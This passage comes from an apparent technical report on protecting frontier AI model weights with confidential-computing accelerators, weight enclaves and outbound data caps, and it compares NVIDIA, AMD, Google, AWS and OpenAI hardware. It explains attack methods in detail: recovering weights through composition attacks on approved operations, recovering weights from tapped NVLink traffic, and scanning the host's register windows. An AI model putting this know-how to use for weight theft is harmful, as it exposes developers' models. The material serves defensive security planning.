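| SC-28(3) | A secure element holds the chip's keys, including an identity key from the factory, where the host cannot reach them | Host software copies the keys and impersonates the chip |
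| IA-3 | The chip attests its identity, firmware and configuration, and authenticates other accelerators without trusting the host | A developer sends weights to a fake or altered chip |
| SC-49 | The chip controls its own memory isolation, and a privileged host cannot override it | A compromised host reads the weights from accelerator memory |
| SC-8(1) | The chip encrypts all data that it sends to other chips | A spy taps the links between accelerators |
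| SR-9 | Tamper protection covers every place where confidential data is unencrypted | A spy probes the compute cores or memory of a running chip |
| SR-9(1) | The chip maker guards against tampering during design, manufacture and integration | Someone builds in a backdoor at the factory |
| SI-7(9), SI-7(10) | The chip verifies its start-up and accepts only firmware that the manufacturer signed | New firmware switches off the other protections |
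| SI-7(15) | The chip checks signatures on all code, down to individual operations, and approved work cannot leak data to a compromised host | A malicious program, or a malicious sequence of approved ones |

Several of these controls depend on details that a product description could easily omit. SC-8(1) requires encryption between the accelerator and the host as well as between accelerators. It also requires the accelerator to cut off the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and to finish encrypting the results before restoring access. If these steps were reversed, an attacker on the host could briefly read the plaintext, and could try again with every request.

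SR-9 covers more than the small part of the chip that stores keys. During computation the weights are unencrypted in the compute cores and often in the accelerator's memory, so those need protection too. The draft leaves the choice of mechanisms to each organisation's risk assessment and lists erasing sensitive data as a possible response to tampering. A buyer would have to specify details such as which intrusions the chip must detect and how quickly it must erase its keys.

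One control in the draft, SR-5(2), turns the list into acceptance tests. Before accepting a delivery, the organisation tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that memory isolation keeps the host out, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These are good tests because each has a clear pass or fail, but they don't cover encrypted links, the response to tampering, or leaks through sequences of approved operations. A buyer could test the links by loading dummy weights with a recognisable pattern, recording the traffic between chips and searching it for the pattern. Sampling will also miss a single doctored chip, so the draft relies on separate inspections, including X-rays and electrical tests, to find one.

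NIST's draft SP 800-239 on AI data centres also lists firmware integrity and accelerator vulnerability among the threats, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

### Dependence on a CPU TEE

Thiergart and colleagues identify gaps between these requirements and the accelerators on the market, using NVIDIA's Blackwell generation as their main example. Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE on the CPU, whereas SC-49 requires the accelerator to control them itself. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, so the accelerators do not meet SR-9.

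In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the weights become readable only inside the measured workload in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and the protected GPU session attached to it. This prevents the cloud provider's administrators from reading the weights as long as the CVM is not compromised. But a flaw in the CPU's isolation or in the CVM's operating system can expose the weights even when the GPU works as designed. The trusted computing base includes chips from two manufacturers and a large body of software.

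How much the accelerator's independence from the CPU matters depends on the attacker. RAND's conditions for SL4 do not require it, so a CPU-based design could meet them if it also resisted physical attack. An SL5 attacker, however, can probably find or buy a flaw in a widely used CPU, and each extra component the design relies on gives that attacker another way in.

### Approved operations that leak in combination

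The other gap remains even when every piece of code has a valid signature. To run a model, software on the host sends the accelerator a queue of small tasks, such as "multiply these matrices" or "copy this result to the host", and the accelerator carries them out in order. Each task uses an operator, a short program for one kind of calculation. Signatures show that the operators are genuine, but not that the order of the tasks or the data they work on is what the developer intended. In a composition attack, someone arranges tasks that are harmless on their own into a sequence that leaks secrets.

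The simplest version of the attack uses the copy operation, which has to be on the approved list because a model needs it to return answers. An attacker who controls the queue points the copy operation at the memory that holds the weights.

If the chip allows copies only from the area where results appear, an attacker can still extract the weights through matrix multiplication. Take a layer whose weight matrix *W* has the rows (2, 5) and (7, 1). Multiplying *W* by the input (1, 0) gives (2, 7), the first column of *W*, and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (5, 1), the second. Users normally don't see these numbers, because they pass through many more layers and only the final answer comes out. But an attacker who can stop the queue after one layer gets them as the result, and extracting a matrix with 10,000 columns this way takes 10,000 requests. Encrypting results before they leave the chip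 doesn't help if the attacker is also a customer, because the chip encrypts them so that the customer can read them.

With GPU-CC, the CVM prepares the queue, so an attacker has to compromise the CVM before tampering with the queue. An accelerator that does not trust the CPU at all has to accept its queue from a potentially hostile host. Removing trust in the CPU therefore makes it more urgent to protect the accelerator against a malicious queue. Thiergart and colleagues discuss two remedies.

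**Checking the sequence in firmware.** Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, built a design of this kind at Huawei's research centre in Zurich and ETH Zurich. They modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU), so that an owner needs to trust only the NPU and nothing on the host. It works roughly as follows:

1. The NPU measures its firmware as it starts. Its root of trust derives the keys for secure channels to the model's owner and to the user who supplies the data.
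2. The host delivers the model and the data as ciphertext.
3. The NPU removes the host's access to the memory that it will use, and only then decrypts.
4. Before the model starts, the NPU attests the list of tasks and the operator binaries. An injected copy task would change the list and fail the check.
5. The NPU runs the model and encrypts the results, and then lets the host read that part of memory again.

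With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, inference slowed by 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and by 0.028% for one with eight billion. Dhar and colleagues needed no changes to the hardware or to PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use, and argue that the approach would work on GPUs and TPUs that also run models as queues of tasks.

This is good evidence that an accelerator can defend itself against its host with little loss of speed, but it is weaker evidence about SL5. The experiments used small models on a chip whose 32 gigabytes of memory could not hold a model with 70 billion parameters. Dhar and colleagues also assume that the NPU itself is trustworthy and exclude side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from signals such as timing or power use. The SL5 draft includes these attacks among its threats. Because accelerators should accept only firmware that the manufacturer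 signed, a developer also cannot make this change to someone else's chip without the manufacturer's help.

**Restricting work to verified fused kernels.** A kernel is a program that runs on the accelerator, and a fused kernel joins several operations into one. If a single kernel carried the input through every layer and returned only the answer, an attacker could not stop after the first layer. The developer would have to verify that each kernel leaks nothing, alone or in combination with the other approved kernels. The developer could do this without the chip maker, but its software would become more complex, and it would presumably have to repeat the verification whenever a kernel changed. Blackwell would also still depend on the CPU.

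Either remedy suits a finished model better than research, where the code keeps changing. The draft's open questions include whether the remedies are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, and whether accelerators that meet the SL5 requirements will be available in time. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 and puts hardware security first in its list of needs.

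### Weight enclaves and the cap on outgoing data

Since the accelerator may fail, the draft also protects it with a weight enclave, an isolated network inside one building that contains every system with direct access to the weights. (Security engineers also call some TEEs enclaves, but a weight enclave could fill a data hall.) The enclave sits within a larger SL5 network that has no connection to the outside world. Only tested and signed code runs in the enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Research experiments designed by an AI model run outside the enclave, in confined environments on the larger network. Shielded racks stop spies from picking up the machines' electromagnetic emissions.

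Hardware on the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. Like Anthropic's existing limit on outgoing data, it relies on the weights being much larger than a model's useful output. The limit still applies after a broken TEE, a composition attack or a corrupt administrator has exposed the weights, so it is a backstop for confidential computing.

The time a thief needs is the amount of data divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, so at one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second it takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. But a thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with four bits per weight, a quarter of the usual 16, and that part of a model may be dangerous by itself. It advises defenders to assume an effective size at most a tenth of the real size.

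| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 100 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at 16 bits each | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| All the weights, at 4 bits each | 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| RAND's cautious effective size | 100 gigabytes | 1.2 days | 11.6 days |

These times are short for an attacker who is prepared to work for years. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt, and neither rate is low enough for that. At these rates the cap mainly gives defenders time to react, so it needs to be combined with monitoring. A thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out legitimate traffic and probably attract attention, while one who used only a tenth of it to avoid notice would take ten times as long.

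The draft does not specify a limit. RAND's limit for SL4 is 5% of the weights' size per year across all connections, which for a one-terabyte model is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. Copying all the weights at that rate would take 20 years. But at roughly four bytes of text per token, the limit allows only about 400 tokens per second, far too few for a popular public service running behind a single boundary. If the developer splits the service among many protected sites, each with its own limit, an attacker who gets into 20 of them can take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year. A developer should therefore set one limit that covers all copies of a model combined.

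RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits, which some thought extremely useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different deployments. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second allows about 25,000 tokens per second, which might be plenty for a company's internal research but far too little to serve millions of customers. The draft suggests ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. It also says that developers need other controls if the outputs are not much smaller than the weights.

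### Requirements by level

At SL1 and SL2, RAND asks for encryption in storage and in transit. From SL2, it also asks for the keys to be kept in a key management system. Requirements that affect the accelerator and its surroundings increase from SL3.

| Requirement | SL3 (RAND) | SL4 (RAND) | SL5 (RAND) | SL5 draft (Thiergart and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | About 10 professionals, months, $1 million; or an insider | About 100 people, a year, $10 million | About 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Same as RAND's SL5 |
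| Protection in use | Dedicated servers; no TEE required | TEE, when available | HSM-like device, or a completely isolated network | Accelerator that isolates itself from the host, inside a weight enclave |
| Keys | Key management system | Weight key originates and stays in the TEE | No recovery route for a lost key | Secure element that the host cannot reach |
| Code | Interfaces that make copying hard | Audited, signed code that outputs only the response | Hardware permits only inference and fine-tuning | Signed operations that cannot leak data in combination |
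| Physical protection | Guarded or locked data centre | TEE resists physical attack, strength unstated | Tamperproof enclosure and armed guards | Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted; shielded racks |
| Links between chips | No separate demand | No separate demand | Synchronisation across GPUs left open | Encryption and mutual authentication |
| Outgoing data | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, where users may run arbitrary code | 5% a year across all connections, enforced in hardware | 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network | Hardware cap, figure undecided |
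| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | No number given |

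## Choosing an accelerator that can meet the requirement

The choice of accelerator determines which of these requirements a design can meet, because a developer can add little to the hardware after buying it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator into the protected area. Native support means that the chip protects the weights itself, while bridging extends a TEE on the CPU to cover a chip that lacks native support.

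### Native support and bridging

A chip with native support for confidential computing receives the weights encrypted, decrypts them itself and keeps the decrypted weights in private memory. It encrypts results before they leave, turns off its debugging and measuring features while it computes, and signs attestations. The weights can reach such a chip in two ways.

On the direct route, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. It either generates the key or gets it from a KMS that has checked its attestation. Software on the CPU passes along data it cannot read, so the CPU needs no TEE. ASCEND-CC, the modified Huawei chip described earlier, works this way.

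The other route uses two TEEs. A program in a CPU TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them under a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them over the bus. NVIDIA's GPU-CC works this way when used with a CVM. Existing software can keep preparing the model on the CPU, but this route depends on the CPU's TEE, as discussed earlier.

Bridging has two variants. In the first, features of the CPU or the hypervisor allow only the TEE to access the accelerator. For example, the system might let only the processor cores assigned to the TEE run code that accesses the accelerator, and reserve accelerator memory that the CPU can write but not read. If the hypervisor enforces these rules, the owner has to trust it, and confidential computing is meant to remove the need for that trust. The second variant treats a whole virtual machine as the TEE and includes the attached accelerator in it. This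 variant doesn't need special access rules, but it has the larger trusted computing base of any CVM.

| Design | Where the weights are in plaintext | What the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Native, one TEE | Accelerator | Accelerator |
| Native, two TEEs | CPU TEE and accelerator | Both chips and the software in the CPU TEE |
| Bridged | CPU TEE, bus and accelerator | All of the above, and whatever keeps others away from the bus and the accelerator |

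Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging "not airtight" because the weights travel from CPU to accelerator unencrypted, which exposes them to certain side-channel attacks, among others. They add that a secure version would need memory encryption, isolation inside the accelerator and a way to disable its debugging features. A chip that needs bridging may well lack some of these, so bridging works best on a chip that is already partway to native support.

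A bridged chip might leave open some of the access routes that NVIDIA closes on its own GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a management controller on the motherboard that gives technicians remote access to everything in the server. In confidential mode, the GPU lets this controller see only anonymous health readings. The GPU also disables JTAG, a common hardware debugging interface, and its performance counters, which could reveal what it is computing. An attacker who found any of these routes open on a bridged accelerator could bypass the CPU's TEE.

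### NVIDIA's three generations

NVIDIA has shipped or announced confidential computing on its Hopper (including the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Rubin generations of GPU. These generations differ most clearly in their links.

All three have to protect the link to the host. Hopper does this with a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the CVM and the GPU can access. The CVM puts encrypted data there, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The host can also read the buffer, but sees only ciphertext.

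Blackwell can also use two industry standards. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) establishes trust between a CVM and a device, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe bus between them. The GPU can then read the CVM's memory directly, without the extra copying. The CPU must support both standards, and any switch between the CPU and GPU must let IDE traffic through. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur still described this option partly in the future tense. The general release for a single B200, a Blackwell GPU, used a bounce buffer instead, and NVIDIA noted that encryption key rotation was not yet available in that mode. Buyers should ask which method a particular server uses.

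A large model has to be spread over several GPUs, so the links between them matter. On Hopper, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode puts eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one CVM. To improve performance, NVIDIA left traffic on NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted in this mode.

Someone who tapped that connection might not see the weights themselves, since much of the traffic consists of intermediate results, but could work out the weights from those results. Suppose a spy records the inputs and outputs of a layer that uses the matrix *W* from the previous section, with rows (2, 5) and (7, 1). The input (1, 1) produces (7, 8), and the input (1, 2) produces (12, 9). Subtracting the first output from the second gives (5, 1), the second column of *W*, and subtracting that from (7, 8) gives (2, 7), the first column. A layer with 10,000 columns needs 10,000 suitable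 pairs, which a busy server produces quickly, so the spy could collect them just by listening, without sending the model any requests. Rounding and the other operations between transfers would make a real attack harder.

Some Blackwell servers close this gap. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists encrypted NVLink across up to eight GPUs on HGX B200 and HGX B300 servers. Not all Blackwell products have it. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the RTX Pro 6000 for single-GPU use only. According to the same page, confidential containers require every GPU in the server to be in confidential mode and to belong to one virtual machine, so an operator cannot run protected and ordinary jobs on the same server at the same time.

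Eight GPUs may still be too few, since a terabyte of weights needs at least thirteen H100s. A developer can split a model across several protected servers, but software must then encrypt the network traffic between them, and each server must check the others' attestations before sending anything.

Rubin is supposed to make that unnecessary for all but the largest models. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack, as one security domain that contains 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections among them, but its product page gives no delivery date. On 21 October 2026 the company extended its support for confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72, an earlier 72-GPU rack, and to two eight-GPU Rubin systems, according to 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report does not list the Vera Rubin rack among these systems. A buyer who needs 72 GPUs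 in one security domain should ask for a demonstration on the exact rack, including proof that the NVLink traffic is encrypted throughout.

On the same day, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a model developer run its own software on a dedicated server in someone else's data centre. Until then, choosing NVIDIA hardware had largely meant choosing a confidential virtual machine (CVM) as well.

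None of this satisfies RAND's condition on physical attacks unless the building is also physically secure. NVIDIA aims to stop basic physical attacks, such as inserting a device into the PCIe bus or the CPU's memory connection to record traffic, but Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks out of scope for both Hopper and Blackwell.

### AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI

In a survey of public documentation from around the start of 2026, elsiejang1 found that NVIDIA's GPUs were apparently the only accelerators with confidential computing on the chip itself. AMD came closest, with Instinct GPUs that can work with SEV-TIO, an extension of AMD's CPU protection that uses TDISP to bring devices into a CVM's boundary.

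elsiejang1 classes this as bridging because the GPU has no secure enclave of its own. The comparison is a little harsh. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's main objection to bridging is that data reaches the accelerator unencrypted, and SEV-TIO sets up an encrypted and authenticated channel. What remains is the question of how well the GPU guards the weights after they arrive, along with a dependence on SEV-SNP, which researchers have attacked successfully. AMD would need to show that the host cannot read the GPU's memory by another path, and that links between GPUs have protection too.

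Amazon protects the server around its Trainium chips. Its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath AWS virtual machines, isolates customers from one another and is designed to keep out AWS's own operators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS includes this restriction on operators in its service terms and that an outside firm has reviewed the design. AWS also offers attestation that trusted software is running before the weights are decrypted. But Nitro Enclaves, its TEEs, have historically covered only the CPU, and elsiejang1 found no memory encryption on Trainium comparable to GPU-CC. A developer that trusts AWS to have built Nitro correctly gets substantial protection from individual AWS employees, but not from AWS itself.

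Memory encryption is a less useful criterion for choosing an accelerator than it may seem. elsiejang1 treats the lack of it as a weakness of TPUs and Trainium, but also notes that the H100 protects its memory with access control rather than encryption. The H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, which makes it much harder to tap than a CPU's separate memory modules. Against a software attacker on the host, the important properties are that the chip blocks the read and that a remote owner can verify that it will. Encryption matters more against an attacker who physically opens the package.

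Microsoft's Maia is an open question, and a developer offered capacity on it should ask for the same evidence as for any other chip.

OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño, is a more surprising case, because trusted computing for accelerators headed the company's 2024 list of proposals. When OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June, their announcement covered speed, efficiency and cost but didn't mention isolation, memory encryption or attestation. Jalapeño may still have these features, since launch announcements often leave out security. If it doesn't, hardware changes will probably have to wait for a later generation, because the design had already gone to manufacturing and samples were running models in the lab. OpenAI could still change the firmware, as Dhar and colleagues did with Huawei's chip. Whether Jalapeño has these protections will soon matter in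 practice, because OpenAI planned a first deployment by the end of 2026, in data centres run with Microsoft and other partners.

### What Google protects on its TPUs

Google's public statements about TPUs seem to conflict. At a Confidential Computing Consortium workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs did not yet support accelerator-level confidential computing, and said more demand might put it on the roadmap. elsiejang1, an attendee, had asked because two blog posts about the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, suggested that it did. A month later, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) described a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs and keeps users' data private even from Google.

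The service's servers for receiving and routing requests run on AMD processors in CVMs, which are TEEs in the ordinary sense. The model runs on what Google calls a "hardened TPU platform", with privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". On that platform, only attested programs can run, nobody can open a command line, administrators have no emergency override, and data cannot leave by default. Google extended its Titanium security architecture to TPU hardware for this purpose, starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. Google does not explain which protections the TPU enforces in hardware and which depend on the locked-down software around it.

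The attestation is also mostly internal. Google's servers check one another against Google's reference values before they exchange data. Google publishes fingerprints of the approved programs in a public ledger, but at launch it did not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute service, 21 of them on its architecture. The review covered the hardened TPU platform but not the AMD-based one. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that users get a high level of protection from malicious insiders, and that a rogue administrator should be unable to obtain private data even with hypervisor-level access. Google as a whole could still expose the data, for example if its central job manager, Borg Prime, issued a false authorisation to a modified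 server. The auditors regard this as unavoidable, because whoever designs and builds the chip could always add a way to extract the data.

So both of Google's statements can be true. In 2025, TPUs did not offer customers a TEE of the kind NVIDIA sells, but Google had secured its own TPU servers tightly enough to make a privacy promise about them. Google promises to protect users' prompts and answers in its own service from its staff and outside attackers, but the promise does not cover an outside developer's weights. Some of the controls, such as the ban on command-line access, would also hinder someone trying to steal weights, but a company renting ordinary TPUs cannot assume that it gets those controls.

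The auditors' point about chip designers also applies to weights. When a developer rents NVIDIA GPUs from Google, NVIDIA makes the GPUs and Google runs the data center, so Google alone cannot forge a GPU's attestation. Google both makes TPUs and runs the cloud that hosts them, as Amazon does with Trainium. Even if TPUs had full native support for confidential computing, the developer would still have to trust Google. Apple's privacy-focused cloud service on Google's infrastructure, which Google Cloud (2026) announced, was built with Intel and NVIDIA, possibly in part for this reason. NVIDIA says its GPUs will support the service's inference.

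Later in 2026, Google added a chip called TPU 8tx to its eighth generation, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as "for secure and confidential inference". The October 2025 remark is therefore probably out of date for new TPUs. A developer would still need to learn whether the chip itself blocks the host, whether customers can verify its attestation without relying on Google's internal systems, and whether the links between chips are encrypted.

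### The hardware side by side

In the table, "unconfirmed" marks a point on which a buyer needs a written answer from the maker.

| Hardware | Isolation | Memory encryption | Link encryption | Attestation | Largest protected group | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | GPU blocks the host | No; access control | To host, yes; NVLink, no in eight-GPU mode | GPU, plus switches in eight-GPU mode | 8 GPUs | Shipping |
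| NVIDIA Blackwell | GPU blocks the host | Unconfirmed | To host and over NVLink | GPU and CPU TEE | 8 GPUs on HGX servers; more on NVL72 unconfirmed | Shipping; NVL72 support announced in October |
| NVIDIA Rubin | GPU memory and register states | Unconfirmed | NVLink inside the protected domain | Yes | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Announced; eight-GPU systems added to supported list in October |
| AMD Instinct with SEV-TIO | Through the CPU's TEE | Unconfirmed | To host, yes; between GPUs unconfirmed | Authenticates to the CPU's TEE | Unconfirmed | Integration reported by elsiejang1; availability unconfirmed |
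| Google's hardened TPU platform | Locked-down platform | None found on the chip, as of Ironwood | Between servers, yes; between chips unconfirmed | Internal to Google | Unconfirmed | In use for Google's own service |
| Google TPU 8tx | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Announced |
| AWS Trainium with Nitro | Around the server | None found on the chip | Unconfirmed | Software, before weights are decrypted | Unconfirmed | Server protection in use |
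| Microsoft Maia | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | Chip unveiled in June; first deployment planned by end of 2026 |

An eight-GPU Blackwell server is the best-documented choice for a developer that has to protect weights from a cloud provider's administrators today. Hopper is acceptable if the model fits and the developer is confident that nobody can tap the board.

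### One model on several kinds of chip

Few frontier developers can use only one type of chip. Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, and OpenAI has added deals with Broadcom and AMD to its NVIDIA fleet. The quantities make it hard to give up any of these chips. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, Anthropic will have access to as many as a million TPUs and will rent 600,000 of them through Google's cloud.

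A thief needs only one complete copy of the weights, so the least protected fleet accounts for most of the risk. As an invented example, suppose a developer serves the same model on three fleets, and the yearly chance of theft is 1% from each of the first two and 10% from the third. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 11.8%. Halving the risk on both of the stronger fleets lowers that only to 10.9%, while taking the model off the third fleet lowers it to about 2%.

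That arithmetic is a reason to restrict the most sensitive weights to capable chips. The developer can enforce the rule through its key management service, which would release the decryption key only to hardware on an approved list. The rule has to cover compressed and fine-tuned versions of the model, since those can be nearly as valuable. It also has to apply during training, because a model trained on unprotected accelerators has already had its weights exposed before anyone serves it on a Blackwell. But a company with hundreds of thousands of TPUs and too few protected GPUs would have to limit access to its best model or leave expensive hardware to do other work. elsiejang1 also warns that the rule gets harder to maintain as deployments become more varied.

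Bridging lets the developer keep using the weaker chips. It makes the most sense in a building the developer controls, where guards and locked racks can protect the unencrypted bus. In a rented data centre, the developer may be trying to keep out the same people who could most easily tap the bus.

Otherwise the developer can rely on controls that work with any chip, such as isolated networks, limits on outgoing data and a provider's promises about its staff. These may be enough for a model that needs protection only from criminals. If the model needs SL4, however, they leave out confidential computing, which is on RAND's list, and the developer should be able to explain what makes up for its absence on each fleet.

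Large customers can also ask chipmakers to add confidential computing. Google's representative suggested in 2025 that adding it to TPUs would depend on demand, and a customer for a million TPUs can create substantial demand.

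## Bringing an NVIDIA GPU inside the trusted boundary

Before an NVIDIA GPU can safely hold a model's weights, it must start from genuine firmware, block the host's access, agree on encryption keys with the confidential virtual machine (CVM), and prove its state to a verifier. NVIDIA describes this process in outline but keeps most of the software closed. The most detailed outside account of how the H100 works is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at IBM and Ohio State University pieced together from patents, talks, forum posts and their own experiments.

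The only open-source component is the part of the GPU driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, which the researchers modified to log its exchanges with the GPU. To see which keys NVIDIA's closed CUDA software used, they loaded an altered copy of OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls. They studied a single protected H100 attached to one CVM, so their results don't directly cover Blackwell or groups of GPUs.

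In the threat model, the attacker controls the host completely and can therefore replace the GPU's firmware, change its settings through the server's management controller, record traffic on the PCIe bus, and move the GPU from one virtual machine to another.

### Starting from signed firmware

An administrator turns on confidential mode with a setting stored on the GPU board, which takes effect at the next reset. The H100 then starts several small built-in processors, each of which checks the next one's firmware:

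1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Code fixed in the chip checks the signature on its firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too.
2. The driver tells the FSP where to find the first piece of firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The FSP checks NVIDIA's signature and starts it. That first piece then checks and loads the rest.
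3. The GSP checks and starts the Secure Processor (SEC2), which NVIDIA designed for confidential computing. This step happens entirely inside the GPU, and Gu and colleagues could only guess that it works like the others.

An attacker can try to load altered firmware onto the GPU but cannot sign it as NVIDIA. Validly signed firmware can still have flaws or be a version NVIDIA no longer approves, so the owner needs attestation to find out exactly which version is running.

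### Closing the host's windows into the chip

The host normally reaches a GPU through ranges of PCIe addresses. One range, called BAR0, maps to the control registers, which configure the GPU and report its status. Another maps to the GPU's memory. The host can still access both even after it assigns the GPU to a virtual machine.

Confidential mode puts a firewall in front of these windows. It hides most control registers and blocks the host from a protected region of memory, which can take up about 90% of the total.

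To test how well the firewall hides the registers, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that reads all of BAR0, as an attacker on the host might. The window covers 16 megabytes, so reading it four bytes at a time takes 4,194,304 reads. They ran the program on one H100 in confidential mode and another in ordinary mode.

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 positions) |
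| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

This is good evidence that the firewall works, but it doesn't show that the remaining registers are harmless. The 1,042 readable positions hold about four kilobytes, far too little for a model's weights, though a register whose value keeps changing could reveal more over time. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of these registers do. There may also be more than 1,042 readable positions, because a readable register that contains zero looks the same as a hidden one.

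The scan also didn't test whether the host could write to any register, which might be more dangerous than reading if the register controlled a security setting. Gu and colleagues report no similar scan of the window onto GPU memory, which holds the weights. A buyer could test this memory by filling the protected region with a known pattern and trying to read it from the host.

### One secret and 44 keys

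The CVM and the GPU need to exchange data through the host without letting the host read it. To do this, the driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret using SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the agreement uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a secret even if someone else reads every message.

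An example with small numbers shows how the exchange works. Both sides start from the public numbers 5 and 23. The driver picks the secret number 7, divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The GPU picks 3, divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The driver then divides 10⁷ by 23, the GPU divides 17³ by 23, and both get the remainder 14, which is their shared secret. The host has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10. With numbers this small it could find the secret by trial and error, but at the sizes real systems use, no ordinary computer can.

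The exchange alone doesn't prove who is at the other end, so a dishonest host could pretend to be the GPU. That is one reason the CVM must also check the GPU's certificates.

From the shared secret, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies, small memory transfers, and reports of memory faults |
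| SEC2 | 6 | Encrypting data and signing commands, with separate pairs for applications, drivers and memory wiping |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data: eight engines, two directions, and separate keys for applications and drivers |

Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. A key that encrypts fault reports, for example, cannot decrypt weights. But all 44 keys come from one secret that the driver in the CVM also holds, so an attacker who takes over that driver can get them all.

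### Proving the GPU's state

The verifier, which can run inside the CVM, must confirm that the GPU is a real H100 in an approved state. NVIDIA gives each GPU a unique identity key at the factory by setting microscopic fuses in the chip. When the GPU starts, it measures some of its security settings and derives a second key, the attestation key, for signing reports. The identity key certifies the attestation key.

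The check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier collects five certificates. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU. The driver supplies the other three, which identify the authority that provisioned the GPU, the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root authority.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks the signatures linking the chain.
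3. It asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, with hashes of firmware and settings, and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
5. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of approved measurements for those versions and checks the signatures on the lists.
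6. It compares the records with the approved values. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until then. But the ready mark doesn't prove that anyone has checked the GPU, because either the attestation software or the user can set it (NVIDIA, 2025). A badly written start-up script could mark a GPU ready without checking anything.

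The same mistake is possible with the GPU's development mode, which keeps the encrypted paths but opens the performance counters that full confidential mode disables, and sets the ready mark automatically. If an attacker restarted the GPU in development mode, a deployment that checked only the ready mark would still accept it. Attestation would catch the change because the report identifies the mode. The weight key should therefore be released only after successful attestation, not merely because the GPU is marked ready.

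NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, although its release notes recommend attesting regularly. After a single check, an attacker can't reset the GPU to load different firmware and continue the old session unnoticed, because the reset destroys the session keys. Repeated checks are still useful because NVIDIA may revoke a certificate or withdraw a firmware version while a model is running, and a server checked only at start-up could run for months without detecting the change.

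### What the verifier takes on trust

A verifier can confirm that NVIDIA's records agree with one another, but it has to rely on NVIDIA for the facts behind them:

- NVIDIA kept no copy of the fused key, and its provisioning authority certifies only genuine GPUs.
- The chip measures itself honestly, and the 64 records cover the settings that matter.
- The approved firmware is safe. A matching hash shows that the GPU is running NVIDIA's release, but outsiders cannot read the source code of most of that release.
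- The revocation service is up to date and truthful.
- The firewall and the other hardware protections work as NVIDIA describes them.

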